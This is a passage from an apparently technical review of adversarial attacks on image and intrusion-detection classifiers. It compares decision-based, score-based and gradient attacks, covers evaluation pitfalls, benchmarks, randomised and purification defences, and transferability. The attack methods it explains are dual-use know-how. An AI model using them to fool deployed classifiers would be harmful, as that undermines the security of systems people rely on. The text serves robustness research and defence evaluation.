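| CIFAR-10, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
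| CIFAR-10, targeted | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, targeted | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For untargeted attacks, HopSkipJump found smaller changes with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Targeted attacks on ImageNet remained hard for both.

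The targeted white-box Carlini-Wagner attack had an average distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. Targeted HopSkipJump reached a comparable distance on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but did not come close on ImageNet within 25,000 queries. Untargeted HopSkipJump, which has an easier task, took 10,000 to 15,000 queries to get near 0.96 on ImageNet.

After 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump's median change to the image was 0.21. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average was 0.33, though a median and an average are not directly comparable. Even if HopSkipJump did find smaller changes, its loss would not be higher. The Carlini-Wagner attack, at its default κ = 0, also aims for the boundary, so a better result for either attack means only that it found a closer boundary point.

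The same caution applies to success rates. With 1,000 queries, untargeted HopSkipJump found adversarial examples with every pixel within 8/255 of the original for about 70% of CIFAR-10 images. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that rate. Chen and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. At ε = 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled it on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for the white-box basic iterative method. HopSkipJump thus found adversarial examples for some images on which a gradient attack found none, but those examples still lay at the decision boundary.

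HopSkipJump can attack models that have no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues turned every pixel of MNIST images black or white and classified the results with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. With a cutoff of 0.5, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was still at 5 after 25,000.

### Later decision-based attacks

Most later work tries to shorten the distance with fewer queries. Xu and colleagues minimise g(v), the distance to the boundary along direction v, by gradient descent over directions. One query is enough to check whether a slight change in direction brings the boundary closer. The attacker tests the point at the old distance along the new direction, and if the model misclassifies it, the boundary must be closer in that direction.

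Their attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum by estimating the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current direction. A variant, ARS-OPT-S, draws its random probes from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the image's 268,203. Another, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models that the attacker can inspect. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, an ImageNet network. It includes two attacks from 2020. Sign-OPT uses similar sign-based estimates without momentum, and QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that searches a smaller space.

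| Attack | Extra help | 2,000 queries | 4,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.53 | 26.31 | 11.65 |
| Sign-OPT | None | 48.23 | 23.27 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | None | 46.60 | 24.24 | 9.30 |
| QEBA | Smaller space | 16.54 | 8.08 | 3.66 |
| ARS-OPT-S | Smaller space | 25.02 | 10.38 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT | Two substitute models | 9.91 | 4.41 | 3.05 |

At 10,000 queries, PARS-OPT's mean distance was almost three quarters lower than HopSkipJump's, and it was already much lower at 2,000. Most of the improvement on this network seems to come from the substitute models or the smaller search space, since ARS-OPT, which uses momentum alone, did slightly worse than Sign-OPT. Momentum did help on a Swin Transformer, a different kind of network, where ARS-OPT reached a mean distance of 7.21 at 10,000 queries, compared with 9.90 for Sign-OPT.

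An attacker with substitute models could also use those models' scores to guess whether moving past the boundary would raise the loss. PARS-OPT uses the models only to shorten the distance to the boundary.

Khine and colleagues aim for changes that are harder to see. Their attack, LGC, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. LGC searches for a small change to the code, then adds the difference between the reconstructions from the changed and original codes to the original image. In untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, LGC's average structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.977 after 1,000 queries and 0.997 after 10,000, compared with 0.546 and 0.936 for HopSkipJump. LGC also ends each iteration with a binary search for the boundary, so its final loss on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is between about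 0.69 and 6.91.

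## Comparing attacks fairly, and when the usual order reverses

Published results rarely let us compare directly the losses that attacks reach. Papers on decision-based attacks usually report distances, while papers on PGD usually report robust accuracies, often for different networks and budgets. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini calls comparing defences across different set-ups the most common comparison in the literature. He likens it to calling one type of network better than another because it scores 99% on MNIST while the other scores 95% on CIFAR.

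### Measuring loss fairly

A fair comparison uses the same model, inputs, norm and ε for every attack. It leaves out inputs that the model misclassifies before any attack, since their loss is already high.

Attacks maximise different things, so the experimenter needs to compute the same loss for all of them from the final images. Computing cross-entropy directly from the logits is best, because a true-class probability that rounds to zero would give an infinite loss. If a minimum-norm attack returns an image outside the budget, it has failed at that ε, and the experimenter should use the loss of the original image instead.

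Stopping on success should be switched off where possible. If an attack can't run without it, its loss should be reported in a separate column, since the stopping rule may account for most of the difference from PGD.

The number of steps is a poor measure of how much compute an attack uses. A PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, while a Square Attack query takes only a forward pass. AttackBench counts both kinds of pass, so 100 steps of Auto-PGD count as 200 passes and 5,000 Square Attack queries count as 5,000. Restarts and searches over settings add to the total too, and Cinà and colleagues point out that some attacks gain an unfair advantage by running these internally.

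Attacks should sometimes be compared at convergence rather than at equal compute. Carlini and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000, so an evaluation should let each attack converge. To test for convergence, they suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not fool more inputs. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. A plot of loss against the number of passes shows how fast an attack works and where its loss levels off.

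The plot should show the highest loss so far, not the loss at the latest step, because PGD can cycle or overshoot. For decision-based attacks, it is fairer to use the loss of the image the attack returns. HopSkipJump may reach a much higher loss along the way than its final loss, but an attacker who sees only labels cannot tell when this happened.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the mean loss. Suppose one attack on a two-class model reaches a margin of 40 on two images out of ten and −1 on the rest. Its mean loss is 8.25, but its median is only 0.31. Another attack that reaches a margin of 3 on all ten images has a mean and median of 3.05. But if an attack succeeds on fewer than half of the images, the median is usually the loss on an image where it failed. The mean, the median and the success rate are therefore all worth reporting.

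Averages can also hide that two attacks succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD on targeted DLR left a robust accuracy of 33.61%, and FAB, a white-box minimum-norm attack, left 31.19%. Robust accuracy fell to 29.35% when they counted every image that at least one of AutoAttack's four attacks fooled. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count for judging a defence. The equivalent for loss is the highest value that any attack reaches on each image.

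### Sanity checks

An attacker who can do everything that another can should do at least as well. Carlini and colleagues use such comparisons to detect broken attacks, but they warn that an evaluation can pass all their checks and still be wrong.

An iterative attack should beat a single-step attack. If it doesn't, it probably has a bug or too large a step size. Plotting its loss on a single image can help find the problem, since the loss should improve at nearly every step.

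The developers of a defence called Sabre disputed this check in a reply that *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reproduces. They argued that iterative attacks would do better only if they stopped perturbing images that the model already misclassified. An attack that keeps its best image doesn't need such a rule. The 2024 paper reports breaking Sabre by fixing one line of code.

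White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker with full access to a model can also run any black-box attack on it. If a black-box attack does better, the gradients may be masked or the white-box attack may have a poor objective. Carlini and colleagues recommend looking at the individual images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

This check matters because masked gradients have misled researchers before. Kurakin and colleagues expected their ImageNet network, trained against a one-step attack, to resist black-box attackers, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that it did not. Athalye and colleagues later designed new attacks for defences with obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, and broke six of them completely and one partially.

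Passing the check means little if the model is randomised. On one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier, Croce and Hein found a robust accuracy of 11.69% under Auto-PGD and 79.32% under Square Attack. Random changes in the model's scores obscure which squares help Square Attack, so its failure there is not evidence that the gradients are sound.

A larger ε allows every perturbation that a smaller ε does, so an attack should fool at least as many inputs, and the maximum loss cannot fall. If an attack does worse with a larger budget, it has missed perturbations at least as effective as the ones it found with the smaller budget. FGSM failed this check on Kurakin and colleagues' standard ImageNet network, probably because it overshot at the largest budget.

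With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above that level at this budget, the attack isn't working properly.

### When Square Attack beats Auto-PGD

In many of Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack fools more images than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. The table gives robust accuracies for five of these cases. As in their other comparisons, Square Attack used 5,000 queries and each Auto-PGD run used 100 steps. The targeted DLR column combines nine runs.

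| Network | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% |
| Atzmon, MNIST | 99.35% | 99.10% | 94.16% | 90.86% |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 89.98% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% |

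On the CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, the cross-entropy objective causes the problem because its gradient rounds to zero. Auto-PGD fools more images than Square Attack when it maximises DLR instead.

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack beat Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss on seven of the 28 deterministic networks with an ℓ∞ budget, but switching Auto-PGD to the targeted DLR loss put it back in front on six of the seven. The exception is the network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack was still ahead by about 12 points. FAB did not fool it on any of the images the network had classified correctly. Masked gradients are the likely cause, since Auto-PGD and FAB both use gradients and both did badly with objectives based on logits.

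On MNIST, changing the loss does not restore the usual order. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of nine networks, and it reduced robust accuracy on the ninth to 0%. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD gave the same result with cross-entropy as with targeted DLR, so the choice between these losses does not explain why Square Attack did better. Restarting Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, for five runs in total, lowered robust accuracy to 89.40% and closed more than half of the gap with Square Attack. This suggests that Auto-PGD's gradients lead to an adversarial example from some starting points but not others, which would be expected if the gradients are partly masked. HopSkipJump also fooled this network more often than a white-box attack did.

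Both problems seem to affect Atzmon and colleagues' MNIST network. Replacing cross-entropy with targeted DLR lowered its robust accuracy by 4.9 points, and Square Attack lowered it by another 3.3.

One of the MNIST networks also has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 93.97%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy is between 93.32% and 93.96%. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced it only to 95.32%, so it missed adversarial examples for 1.4% to 2.0% of the test images, while Square Attack missed them for at most 0.65%.

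Because Square Attack stops at the first misclassification, it could easily have a lower mean loss on the Mądry network despite its two-point lead. On Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Square Attack probably has the higher mean loss as well, because Auto-PGD on cross-entropy hardly changes the images' classifications and the logits are large enough that even a small overshoot adds a lot of loss.

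### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

The usual order also reverses against a recent defence. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network samples a label from its own probabilities, with some extra random choices, and gets a reward if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, compared with 5.00% for an ordinary network.

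But an attack with no access to the network's gradients did much better. At the same budget, PGD run directly on the reinforcement-learning network left it 48.84% accurate, while adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network left it 8.29% accurate. Zou and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but does not remove them. PGD kept partly reversing its direction on the reinforcement-learning network, where successive gradients had a cosine of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 on the ordinary network.

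Their results under different norms support the same conclusion. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of at most √3072 × 8/255, or 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 2.0 therefore allows every perturbation in that ℓ∞ box, and the ℓ2 attack should fool at least as many images as the ℓ∞ attack.

| PGD attack | Largest possible ℓ2 distance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
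|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| ℓ2, ε = 2.0 | 2.00 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| ℓ2, ε = 3.5 | 3.50 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| ℓ2, ε = 7.0 | 7.00 | 5.00% | 55.77% |

The ℓ2 attack did worse on both networks, and far worse on the one trained by reinforcement learning. If the rows describe the same trained weights, that network's true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, not 65.52%. The ordinary network's results suggest that the ℓ2 attack was weak to begin with.

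Unstable directions are a more plausible explanation for the difference between norms than the one Zou and colleagues give. Their explanation is that ℓ∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and discards its size, but their ℓ2 attack also discards the overall size because it divides each gradient by its length.

The study does not add a clear case of Square Attack beating Auto-PGD. For the reinforcement-learning network, the AutoAttack table lists 16.71% for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 11.96% for Square Attack. But the figures for targeted Auto-PGD and FAB are identical in every row, which suggests that each column counts the images that survived all the attacks up to that point. If so, 11.96% is the combined result of four attacks, not of Square Attack alone.

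### Why loss does not rank models

Two attacks on the same model with the same perturbation budget have the same maximum possible loss, so the one that reaches the higher loss is closer to that maximum. This maximum differs between models and depends on the scale of the logits as well as on robustness.

Suppose an attack on a two-class model reaches a margin of 1 on half of the images and −1 on the rest. The mean loss is 0.81 and robust accuracy is 50%. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no predictions, so robust accuracy is still 50%, but the mean loss rises to 5.00. A developer could rescale the logits to make a model look better or worse on mean loss without changing how easy it is to fool.

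Durgule compared the Fashion-MNIST networks trained on PGD examples at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 to test whether loss can distinguish robust networks from less robust ones. Their mean final losses under PGD were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concluded that mean loss does not reliably indicate robustness.

However, Durgule measured the losses at ε = 0.1 and those accuracies at ε = 0.2. The accuracies at both budgets are below.

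| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 | Mean final loss, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.388 |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.440 |

At ε = 0.1, the two networks have similar losses and accuracies. Their accuracies differ widely only at ε = 0.2, where their losses may also differ widely. Durgule recorded the attacks at both budgets, so comparing the losses at ε = 0.2 should be possible, but the paper reports them only for ε = 0.1.

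The losses and accuracies also come from different samples. The losses were measured on 3,000 images that each network classified correctly before the attack, with one random start per image, while the accuracies cover all 10,000 test images, with three random starts. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives a fairer comparison. About 85% of the images that the first network classified correctly remain correctly classified under attack, compared with 89% for the second. The second network is therefore slightly more robust at ε = 0.1 despite its higher mean loss. This supports Durgule's conclusion, but much more weakly than the contrast between 8% and 68% suggests.

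Durgule found that the number of steps before the first misclassification separated the networks more clearly than loss did. This measure partly duplicates robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the attack never causes the network to misclassify. The timing of the other misclassifications also shows how quickly PGD succeeds, though it depends on the step size too.

### Benchmarks of attack quality

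Two recent projects systematically rank attacks by perturbation size instead of loss. AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues described again in 2025, tested 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It gives every attack the same limit on forward and backward passes and keeps the best perturbation each attack finds, not the last.

For each network, AttackBench plots robust accuracy against ε for every attack. It also builds a best-known curve from the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image. An attack's optimality depends on the areas under these curves:

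optimality = (A₀ − A_attack) / (A₀ − A_best).

A₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds, measured up to the ε at which the best-known curve reaches zero. For example, if A₀ is 9, A_best is 4 and A_attack is 4.5, the attack's optimality is (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 4), or 90%. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result at every ε, but an attack outside the benchmark could still do better.

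Only a few attacks scored consistently well, including Auto-PGD and the minimum-norm attacks DDN and PDPGD. Auto-PGD's score again depended heavily on the software library. In another comparison on CIFAR-10, it scored 90.9% with AdvLib but only 26% with ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the default loss.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) combines attacks instead of ranking them individually. Scionis and colleagues start with an empty set and repeatedly give more passes to whichever attack improves average optimality most per pass. Some attacks needed only 100 or 200 of their 1,000 passes, which leaves more for restarts and other attacks. The pool includes a new version of Auto-PGD that searches for the smallest perturbation in a single run by shrinking its perturbation budget after each success and enlarging it after each failure.

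They built these combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. The table compares the 12,000-pass version with AutoAttack on the 13 test networks. The last column shows how much lower the combination's robust accuracy was than AutoAttack's, on average, at the ε AutoAttack normally uses.

| Norm | Optimality at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at least as low as AutoAttack's | Average improvement in robust accuracy |
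|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The combinations clearly improve on AutoAttack under the ℓ2 norm but not under ℓ∞, where AutoAttack is slightly better at its usual ε. The optimality scores are somewhat biased towards the combinations, because the best-known curve comes from the same pool of attacks. AutoAttack also often needs fewer passes, because it stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds. Under ℓ∞, its average ranged from 192 passes on the weakest test network to 6,691 on one of the strongest.

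Scionis and colleagues also rank defences by the whole curve, comparing each defence with the most robust result any network in the pool achieved on each image. This avoids choosing a single ε, but the ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms they tested.

Neither project measures how confidently a model errs. An attack that always stops exactly on the boundary can score 100% for optimality, and one that pushes an image further gets no credit for the extra loss. Both projects use only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot faithfully test defences that mask gradients. Their combinations could substantially overestimate the robustness of a network like Xiao and colleagues', where Square Attack found adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.

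## What a higher loss is good for: noise, defences and transfer

If an attacker tests an image on a fixed model and later submits the same image to the same model, the attacker gains nothing by raising the loss beyond the decision boundary, because the model is wrong either way. Extra loss can matter when something changes between the test and the submission. Random noise may alter the input or the model, a defence may clean the image, or the attacker may be targeting a different model.

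### How noise undoes a small margin

Suppose random variation adds a normally distributed amount, with mean zero and standard deviation 2, to the margin m. The model returns to the right answer whenever this amount takes m below zero. The table also gives the chance that a two-class model errs on five independent tries in a row.

| Margin before noise | Cross-entropy before noise | Chance of a correct answer | Chance of five errors in a row |
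|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 50% | 3% |
| 1 | 1.31 | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.13 | 16% | 42% |
| 5 | 5.01 | 0.6% | 97% |
| 10 | 10.00 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

An adversarial example gains most of its reliability from the first few units of margin. Increasing the margin from 5 to 10 doubles the loss but hardly makes the example more reliable.

Against random pixel noise, an attacker may not need to go far past the boundary. Suppose the margin is linear and its gradient has the same size g for all d pixel values. Independent noise with standard deviation s on every value changes the margin by a standard deviation of s·g·√d. A gradient step of size α raises it by α·g·d. The step therefore outweighs three standard deviations of noise when

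α = 3s / √d.

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise of 8/255, the necessary step α is about 0.43/255, or 5% of a budget of 8/255. Real networks have curved boundaries and uneven gradients, so the step may need to be longer.

Curvature can also make boundary points more fragile than the 50% in the table suggests. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) made 25 noisy copies of each adversarial image and took the majority label. If the boundary were flat, about half the copies would fall on each side. But with noise of ℓ2 length 1, the majority label was correct for 99.9% of HopSkipJump examples on MNIST and 77.2% on ImageNet. They conclude that the wrong-class region often bulges into the correct class's region, so most random moves lead back into the correct region. The same noise corrected only 26.6% of ImageNet examples from LocalSearch,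 a score-based attack that does not try to finish near the boundary.

### Randomised classifiers

Croce and Hein leave FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, out of their standard test for randomised classifiers. FAB returns points on or very near the decision boundary, so even a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo the misclassification. To handle the randomness in the attacks they keep, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradient computations before each step, and Square Attack accepts a change only if it improves the average over 20 queries.

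FAB was tested on three versions of one randomised CIFAR-10 classifier. The adversarial examples were built on the first version and reused on the other two.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (attacked directly) | 92.82% | 7.19% | 66.48% |
| Second | 92.31% | 9.15% | 62.71% |
| Third | 90.99% | 11.69% | 63.07% |

Croce and Hein take FAB's poor results to confirm that it is unsuitable for randomised defences. However, FAB did no better on the version it attacked than on the other two, so part of the problem may be that it failed to find good adversarial examples. The Auto-PGD examples lost only 4.5 points when the version changed.

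Random answers also disrupt HopSkipJump's binary search, because a single wrong answer makes it discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's stopping rule requires about 15 queries per search. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, only 46% of searches would be free of errors.

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) replaced the binary search with one that allows for errors. The attack models the probability of the true label as an S-shaped curve along the line between the original image and the adversarial one, with unknown centre, steepness and background error rate. It starts with a uniform distribution over these three unknowns, queries the point expected to reveal most about them, and updates the distribution after each answer. The search stops when further queries would save no more queries in the next stage, which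 estimates the boundary's normal, than they use.

It then calculates how many probes that estimate needs to be as accurate as HopSkipJump's would be on a deterministic model. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ν. Each wrong answer cancels a right one, so only a share 1 − 2ν of the signal remains. The number of probes therefore has to grow by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2ν)².

This is 1.23 for an error rate of 5%, 1.56 for 10% and 25 for 40%.

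PopSkipJump also places its probes much further from the boundary, because a classifier that samples its answers is about equally likely to return either class near the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the probes lie at about 55% of the distance to the original image, compared with 1/3,072 for HopSkipJump. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the longer distance made little difference on deterministic networks.

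The table shows median ℓ2 distances, divided by √d, for the attacks on an MNIST network with a share of its answers replaced by random wrong labels. In the last column, the attacks use the majority answer from three repeats of each query.

| Labels changed | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

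Changing one label in 20 nearly quadrupled HopSkipJump's distance but did not affect PopSkipJump's. Repeating every query helped HopSkipJump, but took 2.35 times as many queries as PopSkipJump at that noise level. Dropout, random cropping and added input noise, which other researchers had proposed as defences, also had little effect on PopSkipJump.

PopSkipJump can search with noisy answers, but the examples it produces do not withstand noise. It aims for the point where the model gives the true label about half the time, and can even finish slightly on the correct side of the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore used the model's true logits to move each result to the exact boundary before measuring its distance. An attacker who wanted reliable errors would have to continue in the same direction, past the boundary.

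### Correcting an adversarial example by attacking it again

If an adversarial image lies just past the boundary, a defender can try to push it back across. The defender doesn't know the true label but can see the predicted one, so Morimoto and colleagues follow the gradient that lowers the model's confidence in that prediction. When the predicted label changes, they take the new one as the original. The method needs a separate detector, because it would otherwise turn correctly classified clean images into errors.

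The table shows their results for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with the basic iterative method as the second attack. Distances are average ℓ2 distances.

| First attack | Distance from the original | Distance to the new label | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0046 | 99.2% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.270 | 0.0008 | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0047 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0005 | 100% |
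| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0305 | 91.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0001 | 100% |

HopSkipJump's examples needed a push of only about 0.02% of their original perturbation. LocalSearch's examples were furthest past the boundary and had the lowest correction rate, but the correction method still corrected more than 90% of them.

Morimoto and colleagues used the default settings of the Foolbox library, which seem to make even FGSM and the basic iterative method search for small perturbations. One default step of the basic iterative method would change every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, an ℓ2 distance of 2.77. The average distance was a tenth of that, so the software must have shortened the steps. These correction rates are therefore weak evidence about PGD examples that use the whole budget to raise the loss.

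Targeted attacks, especially FGSM, were harder to correct. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 correction rates when both the first and second attacks were FGSM. The target was the network's second or fifth choice for the clean image.

| First attack | Corrected, second choice | Corrected, fifth choice | Distance, fifth choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.7% | 12.2% | 9.179 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.7% | 85.6% | 0.444 |
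| Carlini-Wagner | 99.7% | 87.7% | 0.268 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7% | 86.3% | 0.655 |

A long perturbation can carry the image into a region where the nearest other class is not the original one. Suppose the target has a logit of 5.1, a third class 5.0 and the true class 1.0. A tiny change to the image removes the target's lead, but the model then chooses the third class, which is also wrong. The true class is 4.1 behind the target, and the cross-entropy is 4.75. The predicted label changes easily, but the high loss makes the correct label hard to recover. Morimoto and colleagues found failures of this kind when they plotted targeted FGSM examples, though they did not report losses.

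Older cleaning methods also tended to do better on Carlini-Wagner examples than on FGSM examples. In results that Morimoto and colleagues reproduce from a 2022 study, a denoising network restored the correct CIFAR-10 label for 73.1% of Carlini-Wagner examples and 45.5% of FGSM examples. JPEG compression restored it for 40.4% and 9.3%, respectively. Blurring the whole image worked about equally well on both, at 27.7% and 27.9%.

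### An exception in intrusion detection

Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, found a different pattern in network traffic. Their classifier labels traffic records as benign or malicious. Before classification, a diffusion model adds random noise to each record in small steps, then uses a trained network to remove the noise. This is meant to mask the adversarial change without destroying the record.

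The classifier was 86% accurate on unmodified traffic and 2% under FGSM with ε = 0.03. The table gives the classifier's highest accuracy on two traffic datasets after cleaning. JSMA is an attack that changes a few selected features.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| JSMA | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative method | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| FGSM | 77.9% | 78.4% |
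| Carlini-Wagner | 73.9% | 75.8% |

DeepFool fits the boundary explanation. As a minimum-norm attack, it normally goes only slightly past the boundary, so its examples should be easy to clean. Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0 should be just as easy to clean, but they were the hardest.

Merzouk and colleagues do not report κ or how far DeepFool overshot the boundary. A large κ could explain the result, since it would put the Carlini-Wagner examples well inside the wrong class. But on UNSW-NB15, cleaning these examples worked best with 17 noise steps, 2.7 times fewer than for FGSM. Larger FGSM perturbations needed more steps, so the Carlini-Wagner perturbations were probably small, which makes a large κ less likely. Fewer steps also damage the record less, so accuracy should have been higher than for FGSM. Without the missing settings, the result is evidence against a general rule that distance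 from the boundary predicts how easily a defence can clean an example.

The basic iterative method took 100 steps and would normally reach a higher loss than FGSM, but its examples were no harder to clean. Raising ε did make cleaning harder. As ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05 under FGSM, the best accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.3% on UNSW-NB15 and from 79.5% to 77.5% on NSL-KDD. How well this defence works seems to depend more on the size and form of the perturbation than on the loss.

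### When a higher loss helps the defender

A defender can also look for adversarial inputs and reject them. A²D, one detector that Morimoto and colleagues tested, attacks each input and flags it if its label changes unusually quickly. Examples near the boundary are easier to detect this way. On CIFAR-10, A²D detected 99.6% of Carlini-Wagner examples but only 81.2% of FGSM examples. It also flagged about 13% of clean images.

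A higher loss can make an attack easier for other detectors to catch. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that reconstructs a network's earlier layers from its last hidden layer and treats large reconstruction errors as a sign of an attack. On 1,000 successful PGD examples, the paper compares the direction that raises the classification loss with the direction that lowers the detector's score. The median cosine between them was −0.76, so a small step towards higher loss usually makes the example easier to detect.

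Yun and colleagues also use a second score, which measures how much the output changes when they slightly transform the image. It gives more weight to inputs near the boundary. Even so, it separated PGD examples from clean images slightly better than it did Carlini-Wagner examples. On CIFAR-10, a PGD example had a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a clean image, compared with 97.1% for a Carlini-Wagner example.

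### Transfer to another model

Carlini and Wagner tested whether adversarial examples built with a higher margin, κ, on a source model are more likely to fool a different target model. Between two ordinary networks, the transfer rate rose steadily with κ until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the target used defensive distillation, κ had to be about 40 for the transfer rate to get that high.

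Kurakin and colleagues' results on ImageNet seem to show the opposite. Their one-step examples transferred more often than their iterative ones, even though the iterative attacks fooled the source network more often.

A made-up pair of two-class models shows how both results can be true. Let a be the distance an image moves along features that both models use, and b the distance along features that only the source uses:

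source margin = −3 + 2a + 4b, target margin = −3 + 2a.

The source responds twice as strongly to b as to a, so an attack on it moves mostly along b. In the table, the fixed-budget attack has an ℓ2 budget of 2 and the Carlini-Wagner attack has none.

| Perturbation | Length | Source margin | Target margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −2.40 |
| Highest source loss within the budget | 2.00 | 5.94 | −1.21 |
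| Shared features only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 13 | 3.58 | 13.00 | 0.20 |

Within the budget, the perturbation with the highest loss on the source model fails on the target, while the one limited to features the two models share succeeds with a much lower source loss. Raising κ works because it lengthens the whole perturbation, including the part along shared features. Without a budget, the attacker can make up for a poor direction by using a larger perturbation.

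An iterative attack repeatedly adjusts its direction to suit the source network, so it can exploit details that another network doesn't share. FGSM takes only one step, so it has less opportunity to do this. Its perturbation is also often longer, because an iterative attack can reverse some of its earlier changes. This extra length may explain part of FGSM's advantage in transfer.

In December 2025, Tao and colleagues compared newer transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-34 as the source, ε = 8/255 and ten iterations. Each figure is the share of images that a network misclassified. Their own attack, AdaNCS, adapts the step for each pixel value.

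| Attack | ResNet-34 (source) | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-T |
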